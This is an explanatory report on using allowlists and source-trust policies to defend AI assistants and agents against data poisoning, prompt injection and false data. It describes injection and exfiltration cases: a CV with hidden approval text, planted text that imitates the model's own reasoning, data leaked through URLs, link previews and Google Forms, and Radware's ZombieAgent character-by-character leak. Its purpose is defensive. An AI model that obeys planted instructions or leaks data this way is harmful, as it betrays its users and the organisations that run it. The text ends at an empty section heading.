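# Allowlists and trust policies for the data an AI system may read, and the limits of source-based defences

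## What source-based defences are and what they defend against

A source-based defence is a rule that accepts, rejects or restricts data based on where it came from rather than what it contains. The source can be a web domain, an exact address, a publisher, an account, a dataset, a tool server or anything else the system can identify. Organisations apply these rules because AI systems read a lot of material that their operators did not write. Some of that material is contaminated, meaning that someone has altered or planted it to make systems that learn from it or read it misbehave or reach false conclusions. The best-known rule of this kind is the allowlist, a list of the only sources a system may use.

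### Where outside data enters

Suppose a buyer at a furniture company asks an AI assistant whether a timber supplier's new terms are worse than last year's, and wants a draft reply. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Outside data has already reached this model through its training set. Developers commonly scrape training text from a wide range of public sources, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Later rounds of training may draw on examples and ratings from large numbers of people. Some training datasets are only lists of web addresses, so a site can change hands after someone lists it and before a developer downloads it.

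The buyer's question then triggers a search of the company's retrieval index, a stored collection of documents from which the system selects passages for the model. The search returns last year's contract and a market report that a colleague saved two years ago from a site nobody remembers. Next, the assistant opens the supplier's website for the current price list, which the supplier can change at any time. It reads the supplier's email and its attachment, both of which could have been sent by anyone who knows the buyer's address. Last, it calls a currency converter run by another firm, and the tool's output is added to the rest of the model's input.

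Assistants that carry out many such steps on their own are called agents. An agent feeds the result of each step back to the model as context for the next, so a bad passage read in an early step can still affect later ones. The entry points differ most in reach. Someone who gets text into a training set may affect every user of the model for as long as it stays in service. A doctored web page affects only the requests that open it, but it requires no access to the training process and can work within hours.

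### Three harms

Data poisoning means planting contaminated data in a training set or a document index. According to NIST, attackers tried this around 2016 against the classifier behind Google's Gmail spam filter, which kept learning from newly received mail. They sent millions of emails to try to make it miss other malicious messages. A coding assistant built on a poisoned language model might suggest insecure code, and the planted share of the training data can be fairly small.

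In indirect prompt injection, the planted material contains instructions written by someone other than the user or the operator, and the model reads them during a task and carries them out. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs: one candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model does. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes his surname as an initial.) Planted text can do more harm when the assistant can take actions. An attacker may use it for exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it, for example inside a web address that the assistant requests.

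The remaining harm comes from false data and needs no instruction. If a page gives the wrong bank details for the timber supplier, the assistant may copy them into the buyer's draft while following only the buyer's instructions. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), false data can corrupt an agent's work in this way, for instance through the values it passes to a tool, even when the agent follows no outside instruction. The harm can also be unintended, since an out-of-date price list does the same damage as a forged one.

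Sources differ on exactly what counts as poisoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in data-security guidance it wrote with the US National Security Agency and other agencies, includes the deliberate insertion of false information into training data. For a defender, it is more useful to distinguish text that contains instructions from text that contains false information, because a model that never followed instructions in a document would be immune to prompt injection but would still accept the wrong account number.

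### Why models mix instructions with data

No such model exists, and the reason is how a model receives its input. Programmers solved a similar problem in older software through its design. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the values, so the database can never run a value as a command. Operating systems apply a similar rule to memory. With hardware support, they mark a region as writable or executable, but not both, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) recounts.

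A language model has no such second channel. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved documents into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers label the parts with markers, such as those for the user's turn or a tool's output, and train models to give the developer's instructions the most weight and tool output the least. But the model only learns to follow these labels, and nothing outside it enforces them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels and warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

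A model can mistake data for instructions without an attacker being involved. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client and told the model to summarise messages and never to act on requests inside them. When a friendly message about a team event asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, the model sent one.

The same researchers proposed a way to measure the problem. Treat a model *g* as a function of two arguments, an instruction and a piece of data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra request, and compare what the model does when the probe sits in the data with what it does when the probe sits in the instruction:

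$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two output distributions differ, and the average is over tasks, data and probes drawn from a distribution *p*. A model that just concatenated its two arguments would behave identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so Zverev and colleagues built a test set of 9,160 items with probes that have a one-word answer. In one item, the model has to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the paragraph ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe instead of treating it as data. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they appear in the data, counting only those it answers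 when they appear in the instructions.

Nine models of that period scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Careful wording of the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped to generate the test items, which may have inflated its score. Further training raised the average score of the seven other models that could be trained from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%. These figures are dated, and the test was somewhat harsh because it placed the data in the user's turn, where models learn to expect requests.

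Newer models resist crude injections much better, but it is less clear that they do so by tracking where text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) asked an agent to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload a private file. On most of the models they tried, a plain command succeeded in 0–2% of attempts. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70%.

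To see why, the researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical web text under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled a whole conversation as user text, including passages of the model's genuine reasoning. The classifiers rated those passages 85% "own reasoning" and 2% "user", so style had overridden the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is good evidence that the label, the model's only trace of the source, has less effect inside the model than the text's style.

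It is an open question whether this can be fixed within present designs. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), a preprint, claims to prove that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space without enforcing a separation between them. The claim does not cover architectures that do enforce one, and perfect prevention is a demanding standard. David C says more cautiously that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is, and gives much the same practical advice, that designers should plan for some of it to succeed.

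### Allowlists, blocklists and the unknown source

If a model cannot reliably ignore an instruction in a document, one remedy is to keep the document away from the model. A blocklist names the sources a system may not use and lets in everything else, while an allowlist names the only sources it may use. They differ only in how they treat a source that nobody has assessed, such as a site that an attacker registered this morning, which a blocklist would let in and an allowlist would refuse.

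Blocklists do poorly against planted instructions. Eric Lawrence works on SmartScreen, the Microsoft service that blocks sites known for phishing, malware and technical-support scams. In *AI Injection Attacks*, a September 2025 post on the blog text/plain, he supports applying such blocking to AI agents but calls it "wildly insufficient", because the set of bad sites grows by the second and a site that carries out prompt injection would probably not be on anyone's list yet. An allowlist blocks the new attack site, but it also blocks every useful page that nobody has approved. This matters little for an assistant that consults twelve databases, but it severely limits one whose job is to search the web. Undecided sources can instead go on a list for a person to review, but each entry takes someone's time.

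The idea comes from ordinary computer security, where administrators have long used allowlists to decide which programs may run on a machine. Antivirus software, by contrast, blocks known bad programs and permits the rest. In *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) judged that allowlists could be significantly better than antivirus software at stopping new malware. They found allowlists more practical on centrally managed machines with a steady set of programs, and strongly recommended them for high-risk environments, where security matters more than unrestricted use.

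### Judging the text, or limiting the action

Defenders can intervene in two other places. One is content inspection, which examines the text itself and tries to catch anything malicious, whoever sent it. Filters that look for known phrases are the weakest version, since an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. More elaborate classifiers face a different difficulty, because they have to detect what amounts to a lie, often without the context that would expose it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) illustrates this with an email, reported to the company by outside researchers, that read like routine office correspondence about a restructuring. The attack worked half the time in testing.

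Limits on actions restrict what bad text can achieve once it gets through. According to OpenAI, an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. A source rule restricts the attacker's influence, while an action limit restricts the capability, for example by requiring the user's confirmation before data leaves or by withholding the capability altogether. Lawrence points out that an agent without access to the user's data and passwords can do little harm but also cannot book a restaurant table. Some designs link the two approaches through an integrity label, which records how far the system should trust a piece of data and stays with that data.

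Source rules are better suited to catching plain falsehoods than injection filters or controls on the system's actions. A wrong account number contains no injection for a filter to find, and copying it into a draft is exactly the action the user wanted, so action controls would allow it. Often the only warning sign is that the number came from an unusual source.

### What a source rule can observe

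How much a system can learn from a document's source depends on what the system checks. Sedgewick and colleagues ranked the properties by which an allowlist can recognise a program, and most of their reasoning also applies to documents. They considered a file's location very weak evidence on its own, because a rule based on location admits any file that someone manages to put there. The evidence is stronger if only authorised administrators can write to that location. A web address has the same weakness, since it identifies the site that served a page and is only about as reliable as the site's control over who can add text. A rule that approves `example.com` admits both the owner's article and a visitor's comment underneath it.

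Approving a publisher saves work because new items need no separate entries on the list, but it assumes that everything from that publisher can be trusted. A digital signature provides a more exact check, showing that the holder of a particular key signed this file and that nobody has altered it since. A cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, shows that the file matches the approved version, whatever its name or location. Even a legitimate update changes the hash, so this check is workable for a fixed dataset but not for a news page. A match shows only that the file is the same as the approved version, so if that version already contained a hidden instruction, the file will still pass.

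None of these properties is direct evidence that the data is true. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies recommend content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, but repeat the caution that this metadata alone cannot settle whether the content is true. With data crawled from the web, no curator has vetted an original to compare against, and a page may change by any amount between visits. The agencies call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" for this data, and suggest accepting an item only when it appears on many separate sites. They say an organisation without the resources to check crawled data should not use it until some infrastructure for trust exists.

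## How organisations decide which sources to trust

An organisation that allowlists a website cannot inspect the pages the site will publish later, so it has to predict what they will contain from the people and procedures behind the site. The same applies to a tool server or a shared folder. A reviewer can read the content before approving it only if the source is a fixed file.

### What a reviewer needs to know

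At the furniture company whose assistant reads a timber supplier's website, a reviewer would start with who can write to the site. If only the supplier's sales staff can edit the pages, the company is relying on a few people it already does business with. Customer reviews on the site would extend that trust to anyone with a web browser. Some writers are easy to overlook, such as the agency that maintains the site or the advertising network that places ads on it. If the supplier lets its domain registration lapse, the next buyer of the domain can control what the assistant reads there.

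It also matters who vouches for the content and what they lose if it is wrong. A supplier that quotes a price under contract has to honour it, while whoever runs an anonymous price-comparison page loses nothing by a mistake. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, urges buyers of datasets and models to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate gives limited assurance because it covers only compromises the supplier knows about, so a supplier that never checked could sign it honestly.

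Publishers also differ in whether they review changes before or after publication. Wikipedia's volunteers remove many bad edits, but a system that reads a page before a bad edit is removed receives the bad version. For a source that is corrected after publication, the reviewer should ask how long a bad item usually stays up.

The system also has to tell whether it has reached the right source. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, warns of "squatting", in which attackers publish malicious tools or agents under names close to legitimate ones. Attackers can do the same with web domains, and matching an address to an entry on a list is harder than it looks.

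A source's past errors are useful evidence, but a simple count can mislead. A newspaper that prints corrections will appear to make more mistakes than one that never admits any. A clean record from normal times is also little guide to the reliability of a site that an attacker has just broken into.

Finally, the reviewer has to ask what damage one bad item could do in this use. A timber trade blog may be good enough for a summary of market gossip but unsuitable as a source of bank details. The damage also depends on what else the assistant can do. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body. They find that risk concentrates where one agent has access to sensitive data, can communicate externally and is exposed to untrusted content.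 The number of pages read matters too. If one page in 10,000 is bad and the assistant reads 1,000 pages a day, the company should expect a bad page about every ten days, which it might tolerate for market gossip but not for payments.

### Accurate is not the same as safe to read

A reviewer who calls a source trustworthy may mean that its statements are usually true, or that its text contains no instructions aimed at the assistant. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. For example, a manufacturer that has always published accurate product measurements could add hidden text telling AI assistants to recommend its products over a rival's.

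The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, describes how Russia uses networks of disinformation sites such as "Pravda" to change what language models tell their users about foreign affairs. This method works through false claims, so the pages don't need to contain instructions for the model.

How much each of the reviewer's questions matters therefore depends on the kind of trust. Past errors and editorial standards bear mostly on accuracy. The risk of hostile instructions depends more on who can put text on the page and whether the publisher removes hidden text, because an editor who checks the visible article may never see a line in the page's code. The company can check a doubtful price against a second, independent source, but that does not help once the assistant has followed a hostile instruction.

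Approving a document for accuracy should also never give it authority over the assistant. The company can accept the supplier's site as a source of prices without letting any sentence on it change what the assistant does. The company needs to enforce that restriction outside the model, because the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions.

### Borrowed judgements

An organisation can ask these questions about each of twelve sources, but with 50,000 domains it has to rely on other people's judgement. The usual substitutes for its own review measure quite different things.

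Tranco is a ranking of the million most popular web domains, which academic researchers built for studies of the web. It combines several existing rankings and by default averages them over 30 days, because the individual rankings fluctuate and are easier to manipulate. The underlying data include how often computers look up a domain name and how widely other sites link to it. A high rank makes it unlikely that an attacker has only just registered the domain, but it does not measure accuracy or show who can write to the site. For example, social networks and video platforms rank near the top, and they publish material from strangers. Whether popular sites carry less contaminated text would have to be measured separately.

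NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sites, comes closer to answering the reviewer's question about past errors. Its journalists score each site out of 100 on nine criteria. Credibility accounts for 75 points and transparency about matters such as ownership for 25, with the most weight on whether the site repeatedly publishes false content. One score covers the whole publisher, so a site's football reports and health pages get the same rating. The criteria do not cover hidden text or the site's security. Some American conservatives accuse the company of political bias, which it denies, and an organisation that adopts the ratings can expect to face the same accusation.

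Wikipedia's editors keep a list of "perennial sources", publications whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They grade these from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", and each entry links to the discussions behind it. A single website can have several entries. *Forbes*, for example, has separate entries for articles by its staff and articles by outside contributors, with a much worse grade for the contributors. An allowlist that recorded only the domain would lose that distinction. The editors also caution that a source's absence from the list implies nothing about its quality, since its reliability may never have been disputed.

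Organisations can use signed provenance records to check who signed a file, but they still have to decide which signers to trust, because a propagandist's signature can be as valid as a news agency's. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the technical standard for content credentials, which are signed records that cameras and editing programs can attach to the files they produce. A missing record is little reason to distrust a file, because many platforms strip these records on upload and ordinary web text rarely carries them.

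The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards in 2024 that do a similar job for whole datasets. A supplier fills in set fields about who issued the data, how and where it originated, and what licence and intended uses apply. Buyers can compare datasets and see which answers are missing. The answers are the supplier's own declarations, so they are stronger evidence when the supplier backs them with an audit or with the kind of log that the NSA and its partners recommend, a signed ledger that people can add to but whose old entries nobody can secretly alter.

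Another substitute is agreement among many sites, which these agencies recommend for crawled data because an attacker would have to poison many of them. This works only if the sites are independent. Sites may agree because they copied one another, and a disinformation network consists of many sites repeating the same claim. FDD warns that agents that search and summarise by themselves can cite poisoned sources and so amplify them.

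### What official guidance asks for

In their 2025 data-security guidance, the agencies advise system owners to use data only from authoritative sources "to the extent possible", but they give no test for what makes a source authoritative. They also advise organisations to verify a dataset before taking it in, sign it at that moment, and record the path the data follows through the system. Anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision.

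The same agencies distrust judgements about domains when the data comes from a web crawl, but an organisation has more evidence for judging a named supplier. It can demand hashes and certificates, and buy elsewhere if the supplier refuses.

NIST focuses more on what happens when the choice of source fails. It warns that finding poisoned items in a large training corpus may be very difficult. For material that a model reads during a task, it suggests using several models with different permissions, or giving a model access to doubtful sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

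In guidance from 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents built on language models should consider the trust level of data sources when they make decisions. The practices they list for this are limited to setting a clear order of priority among instructions and providing relevant context through retrieval. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, the style of a passage could easily override its label, so a model that has to weigh each source itself will do so unreliably. A safer reading of the guidance is that the software around the model should apply the trust level, for instance by withholding a tool after the model has read a low-trust page.

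The agencies are more specific about tools. They say developers should check that third-party components come from trusted sources, keep a registry of them, and restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions that someone regularly verifies as secure. Approving a version is stricter than approving a supplier, because each update needs a new approval. The agencies also want logs to record what information an agent retrieved, and answers to show where their key parts came from.

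Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that the NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes as the de facto standard. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the agency found weaknesses including poor approval workflows and limited audit logging. According to its specification, the protocol cannot enforce consent or tool safety. A server's correct use of the protocol is therefore not evidence that its owner or data can be trusted.

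European guidance combines source selection with other controls. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) lists retrieval from trusted sources among other countermeasures, which it expects to make attacks harder but not to guarantee immunity, according to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*. BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, also wrote *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), which recommends limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions.

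Some of the newest advice is provisional. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim recommendations on agents after several incidents of unsanctioned activity by AI models. Formal guidance will replace them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls for particular kinds of AI system, and the proposed cases include single agents and groups of agents.

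### Turning judgements into a policy

A written policy keeps these judgements in use after the people who made them leave. It starts with an inventory of what the organisation's AI systems already read, including the folders, plug-ins and searches that staff connected without asking anyone. The organisation cannot set rules for sources it does not know about. According to Help Net Security's report on IBM's 2025 breach research, a breach cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of ungoverned "shadow" AI. That is a correlation, and such organisations may be careless in other ways too.

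The organisation then sorts the sources into tiers and gives each tier a permitted use. If the only options were "approved" and "refused", a reviewer would have to either reject a useful trade blog or allow it the same uses as a contract.

Each source also needs a named owner. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask organisations to state in their policies who owns the risks from agents. For a source, the natural owner is someone who knows its subject and would notice an error. Approval works better if someone from the security team also takes part, because the subject expert can judge whether a site is accurate but probably can't tell who is able to insert text into it. The request should state the intended use, so that people don't gradually start treating approval for background reading as approval for payments.

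Some work is too urgent for this procedure. An exception should name the person who granted it, cover one purpose and expire on a set date. If there is no way to get an exception, staff tend to paste text from the unapproved source into the assistant, and the system then records it as coming from the user.

Ordinary approvals should also expire unless somebody renews them. The agencies describe a system that checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up, which lets an attacker later exploit the outdated "allow" decision. Approval of a source becomes outdated in much the same way when a site changes hands or opens a comment section. The agencies also advise operators to regularly compare their registry of agents with the agents actually running. An organisation can similarly compare its list of approved sources with the logs of what the assistant has read.

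Deleting a source from the allowlist stops the assistant from reading it again, but copies may remain in the retrieval index, in the assistant's stored memory and in answers that staff have already acted on. Full removal includes tracing those copies, which the organisation can do only if it recorded where each passage came from.

### An invented example: a hospital medicines assistant

Suppose a hospital gives its wards an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. The assistant cannot prescribe, order stock or change a patient's record. The hospital's chief pharmacist is responsible for the policy on which sources the assistant may read.

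| Tier | Sources | Permitted use | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital's own medicines list and dosing protocols | State a dose, with the passage and its version date | 12 months |
| 2 | The national medicines regulator's product information and safety notices | State a dose with a quotation; refer any conflict with tier 1 to a pharmacist | 12 months |
| 3 | Selected medical journals and manufacturers' websites | Give background under the source's name; never supply a dose | 6 months |
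| 4 | Everything else, including patient forums and incoming email | Give pharmacists leads to check, such as talk of a shortage; never support an answer to a ward | No standing approval |

The assistant may rely most on tier 1 documents because two pharmacists sign every change to them. A separate model reads tier 4 material. It has no access to patient records and can only fill in a short form for the pharmacy, so an instruction planted on a forum can make it do little.

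One evening a nurse asks the assistant for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The regulator published a notice lowering the limit that morning, but the hospital's protocol still gives the old figure. The protocol is a Tier 1 source, and Tier 1 has the most careful review, which makes it slow to change. If the assistant always followed the highest tier, it would give the nurse the old figure, which is now dangerous. The conflict rule makes it stop and refer the nurse to the pharmacist on call.

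A letter from a patient's family doctor is harder to assign to a tier. It may be the best available evidence of which medicines the patient takes at home, but it arrives by email, so anyone could have sent it. The hospital leaves it in tier 4 and lets the separate model copy medicine names and doses into the form. A pharmacist confirms them with the doctor's surgery before anyone uses them.

In the spring a shortage forces the hospital to import a medicine whose only leaflet comes from a foreign regulator. After a colleague checks the translation, the chief pharmacist grants a 30-day exception for that leaflet alone. In the summer a manufacturer sells one of its product websites to a marketing firm. The member of pharmacy staff responsible for the site removes it from tier 3, the technical team deletes its pages from the index, and the pharmacy uses the logs to find every answer that has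 cited the site since the sale.

Even this cautious design allows more than some official advice does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a question about a dose is not low-risk. A hospital that followed this advice strictly might let the assistant find the right passage but leave the nurse to read the dose from it.

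### Who gets left off the list

Source lists tend to favour large, established publishers, particularly those that write in English, because organisations borrow judgements that already have this bias. A popularity ranking puts a site in a language with few speakers below a mediocre site in a widely spoken one. NewsGuard rates sites mainly in North America, western Europe and Australasia, and the perennial sources list belongs to the English-language Wikipedia. If assistants cite only listed publishers, those publishers gain readers and links, which improves their position in the next ranking.

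The official guidance contains the same tension. The NSA and its partners want data from authoritative sources, but they also want training data to represent all the relevant information on a topic, to reduce statistical bias. An organisation that chose its authoritative sources from the top of a popularity ranking would probably not get data that representative.

Defenders of source lists can reply that none of the questions a reviewer should ask are about size. Size influences the decision when an organisation relies on a ranking instead of answering those questions. A regional health service that publishes in Welsh, with three named editors and no comment section, may do better on them than a famous portal with a lot of advertising and readers' posts. An organisation can also treat an unlisted source as unassessed instead of unreliable, allow limited use of it in a lower tier, and let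 anyone propose it for review.

The reply is convincing for a hospital with a few dozen sources but much weaker for a system that searches the whole web, where a strict list greatly reduces coverage and no one can assess every site left off it. Even in the hospital, a fair review needs a qualified reader. If no pharmacist there reads Somali, even a good Somali-language guide to diabetes medicines will stay in tier 4.

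## How a web allowlist is checked when a system opens an address

A reviewer approves a website, but the software that enforces the approval receives only a string of characters, such as `https://oaktimber.example/prices?year=2026`. Before an assistant opens that address, the software has to work out which server it leads to and whether the allowlist covers that server. Some products have made mistakes in this comparison, and in others private data left through a site on the list even though the comparison worked as designed.

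### From an address to a verdict

The host is the part of the address between the double slash and the next slash, here `oaktimber.example`. It determines which server receives the request. The path, `/prices`, identifies a page on that server. The query, which starts at the question mark, passes extra text to the server.

The same host can be written in several ways, so the software first converts the address to a standard form, which programmers call normalisation. Docker's *Fetch Tool* documents this step and the later ones for a tool that reads web pages on behalf of AI agents. The tool ignores capitalisation and removes a final dot after the host, because otherwise anyone could get past a blocklist by adding one. It does not normalise every form of an IP address, the numeric address of a server. People usually write an IP address as four numbers separated by dots, but it can also be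 written as one large number, which a blocklist entry in the usual form would miss. An allowlist is safer here because the tool refuses any address that matches no entry.

The software then extracts the host, and it should use the same rules as the program that will fetch the page. Searching the whole address for an approved name is unsafe because the name can appear outside the host. In `https://oaktimber.example@offers.example/`, everything between `https://` and the @ sign is a user name, and the request goes to `offers.example`.

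The system then compares the host with the list. Whoever owns `oaktimber.example` also controls every name that ends in `.oaktimber.example`, so a correct check compares the end of the host, starting at a dot. Without the dot, a check for `example.com` would also accept `badexample.com`. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code accepted any host whose first characters matched a trusted domain. An attacker could put a trusted name in front of their own domain, and the assistant would contact it without asking the user. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111.

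If the host passes, the software looks up its IP address in the domain name system (DNS). An approved name can point to a machine inside the organisation's own network, either by mistake or because an attacker controls the domain's records. The assistant would then fetch internal pages that outsiders cannot reach, which security engineers call server-side request forgery. Docker's tool blocks connections to private addresses by default, even for allowlisted hosts. It checks the IP address when it connects, because an attacker could otherwise change the DNS record between the check and the request. This protection does not cover requests that Docker's desktop program routes for the tool. The lookup also cannot show whether the domain still belongs to the organisation that the reviewer approved, a weakness shared by lists of training data.

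The software sends the request only after this check. The server may answer with a redirect, which directs the software to another address. Many legitimate sites will redirect a visitor to any address that a link specifies, so the software has to run the whole check again on each new address before it reads anything there. Docker's tool does this, and if a redirect leads to a different host, the tool also drops any passwords or access keys that the operator attached to the original request.

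The last step concerns addresses in the assistant's own answer. If the answer contains an image, the user's browser loads it as soon as the answer appears, without using the tool that fetches pages. Websites can restrict this with a content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load images and other material from. Links can cause automatic requests too. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* describes how messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message, so a link that an agent writes can leak data before anyone clicks it.

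### Six addresses against a two-entry list

Suppose the furniture company allows the timber supplier's own site, `oaktimber.example`, and `filehost.example`, a hosting service where the supplier keeps its price files. Each entry also covers subdomains, and the software follows all the steps above.

| Address | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://OakTimber.example./prices` | Allowed | Normalisation removes the capitals and the final dot, which leaves `oaktimber.example`. |
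| `https://oaktimber.example@offers.example/prices` | Refused | The text before the @ sign is a user name, and the host is `offers.example`. |
| `https://oaktimber.example.offers.example/prices` | Refused | The host ends in `offers.example`, whose owner chose the rest of the name. |
| `https://оaktimber.example/prices`, with a Cyrillic first letter | Refused | The Cyrillic "о" is a different character, so this is a different domain. |
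| `https://newcustomer.filehost.example/prices` | Allowed | The host is a subdomain of `filehost.example`. |
| `https://oaktimber.example/go/spring`, which redirects to `collector.example` | Refused at the redirect | The first host is on the list, but the second is not. |

The software can tell the Cyrillic address from the genuine one because it compares character codes. The two look the same to a person, so the main danger is that an administrator copies the Cyrillic one from a convincing email into the allowlist. In documentation published in early 2026, Anthropic therefore advised developers to use ASCII characters in their entries where possible and to audit their lists for any other characters.

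The fifth verdict is the only one the company would regret, because the hosting service gives each customer a subdomain and anyone can become a customer. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns about the same mistake with the big cloud providers, where an administrator who wants an agent to reach one storage area at Amazon or Microsoft approves a pattern that covers every customer's. The company can fix this by replacing the entry with the supplier's exact host, `oaktimber.filehost.example`. If the service instead gave customers different paths on one shared host, the company would need a rule that also checks the path.

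### What current products can check

Some tools cannot apply a rule to paths. Anthropic's *Server tools* explains the filters for the two tools that its AI model, Claude, uses on the web: web search, which finds pages, and web fetch, which opens them. A developer can give each tool either an `allowed_domains` list or a `blocked_domains` list, but not both in one request. An entry for a domain includes its subdomains, while an entry for a subdomain covers only that subdomain. Web search also accepts entries with a path, such as `example.com/blog`, but web fetch compares only the domain, so an entry with a path never matches anything.

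Under that last rule, putting `example.com/forum` on an allowlist makes web fetch refuse pages that the developer wanted, and someone will soon notice. On a blocklist, the same entry doesn't stop web fetch from opening those pages, and there is no visible sign of a problem.

Organisations that use several products also cannot simply copy an allowlist from one to another. In Docker's tool, `*.example.com` covers the subdomains of `example.com` but not the domain itself. Anthropic's tools reject that entry as invalid, and correcting it to `example.com` approves the domain itself as well as its subdomains.

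OpenAI's web search tool, described in *Web search*, has a comparable filter. According to *Interface WebSearchFilters*, a reference page for the widely used programming library LangChain, the allowlist takes up to 100 domains and automatically includes their subdomains. OpenAI notes that an earlier version of the tool, still available for older applications, does not support filters. In an unconfirmed report on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, one developer described finding blocked domains among the sources a search had used. Developers should therefore test the filter, which they can do by comparing it with the list of consulted sources that the tool can return.

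Anthropic also restricts web fetch in a way that doesn't depend on a site's reputation. Claude may open only an address that has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results, and not one it has composed itself. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the rule is meant to reduce the risk of exfiltration. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, a post on his blog from the week the tool came out, found this approach to safety the tool's most interesting feature.

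### Why the same list governs what leaves

A system requests a page by sending the page's address to the server, and servers commonly record the addresses they receive. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how attackers exploit this. The attacker plants text that gets the model to add private data, such as the user's email address, to the end of an address on the attacker's site. When the system opens the address, the attacker reads the data in the server's log. The request may load an invisible image in the background, so the user sees nothing unusual.

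Information can still leak this way when the tool is read-only. Claude's web fetch can request pages but cannot submit anything to them, yet dyb points out in *The Read-Only Lie* that the address alone can carry information out.

An entry on an allowlist therefore lets the assistant both read what the site publishes and send text to it. A reviewer needs to check both the quality of the content and whether an attacker could see what the site receives, which is possible on many reputable services. PromptArmor gives the example of Google's document service, which many companies approve because their own files are on it. The same domain hosts Google's online forms, and opening a suitably constructed address can fill in a form that belongs to an attacker. npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, lets anyone with a free account publish a package, so an agent with permission to publish could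 be tricked into putting private data there.

Anthropic's service had this weakness. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, a 2025 post on a security blog, showed that an attacker could misuse the company's file-storage interface, which Claude's code-running environment could reach by default. The post suggests that the environment should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A list of domains cannot express that rule, because the user's and the attacker's accounts are at the same domain.

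Anthropic suggests that developers whose applications combine untrusted input with sensitive data switch web fetch off, restrict it to known safe domains or limit the number of pages it may open. The tool has no page limit by default. OpenAI has since introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits outgoing requests for the same reason.

### Ready-made addresses and ZombieAgent

One defence is to forbid the model to compose web addresses. OpenAI did this in 2025 after earlier attacks on ChatGPT, allowing the assistant to open an address only exactly as it had received it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the security company got around this rule. An email contained hidden instructions and a set of complete addresses on the attacker's site, one for each letter and digit. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do something with the inbox, it read the email, found the private information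 and opened the address for each character in order. The attacker reconstructed the information from the sequence of visits.

ChatGPT had not altered any address. The rule was based on the assumption that data could leave only as text inside an address, but the choice of which address to open also conveys information. Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a press report from January 2026, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has supplied it in the chat.

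### OpenAI's exact-address check

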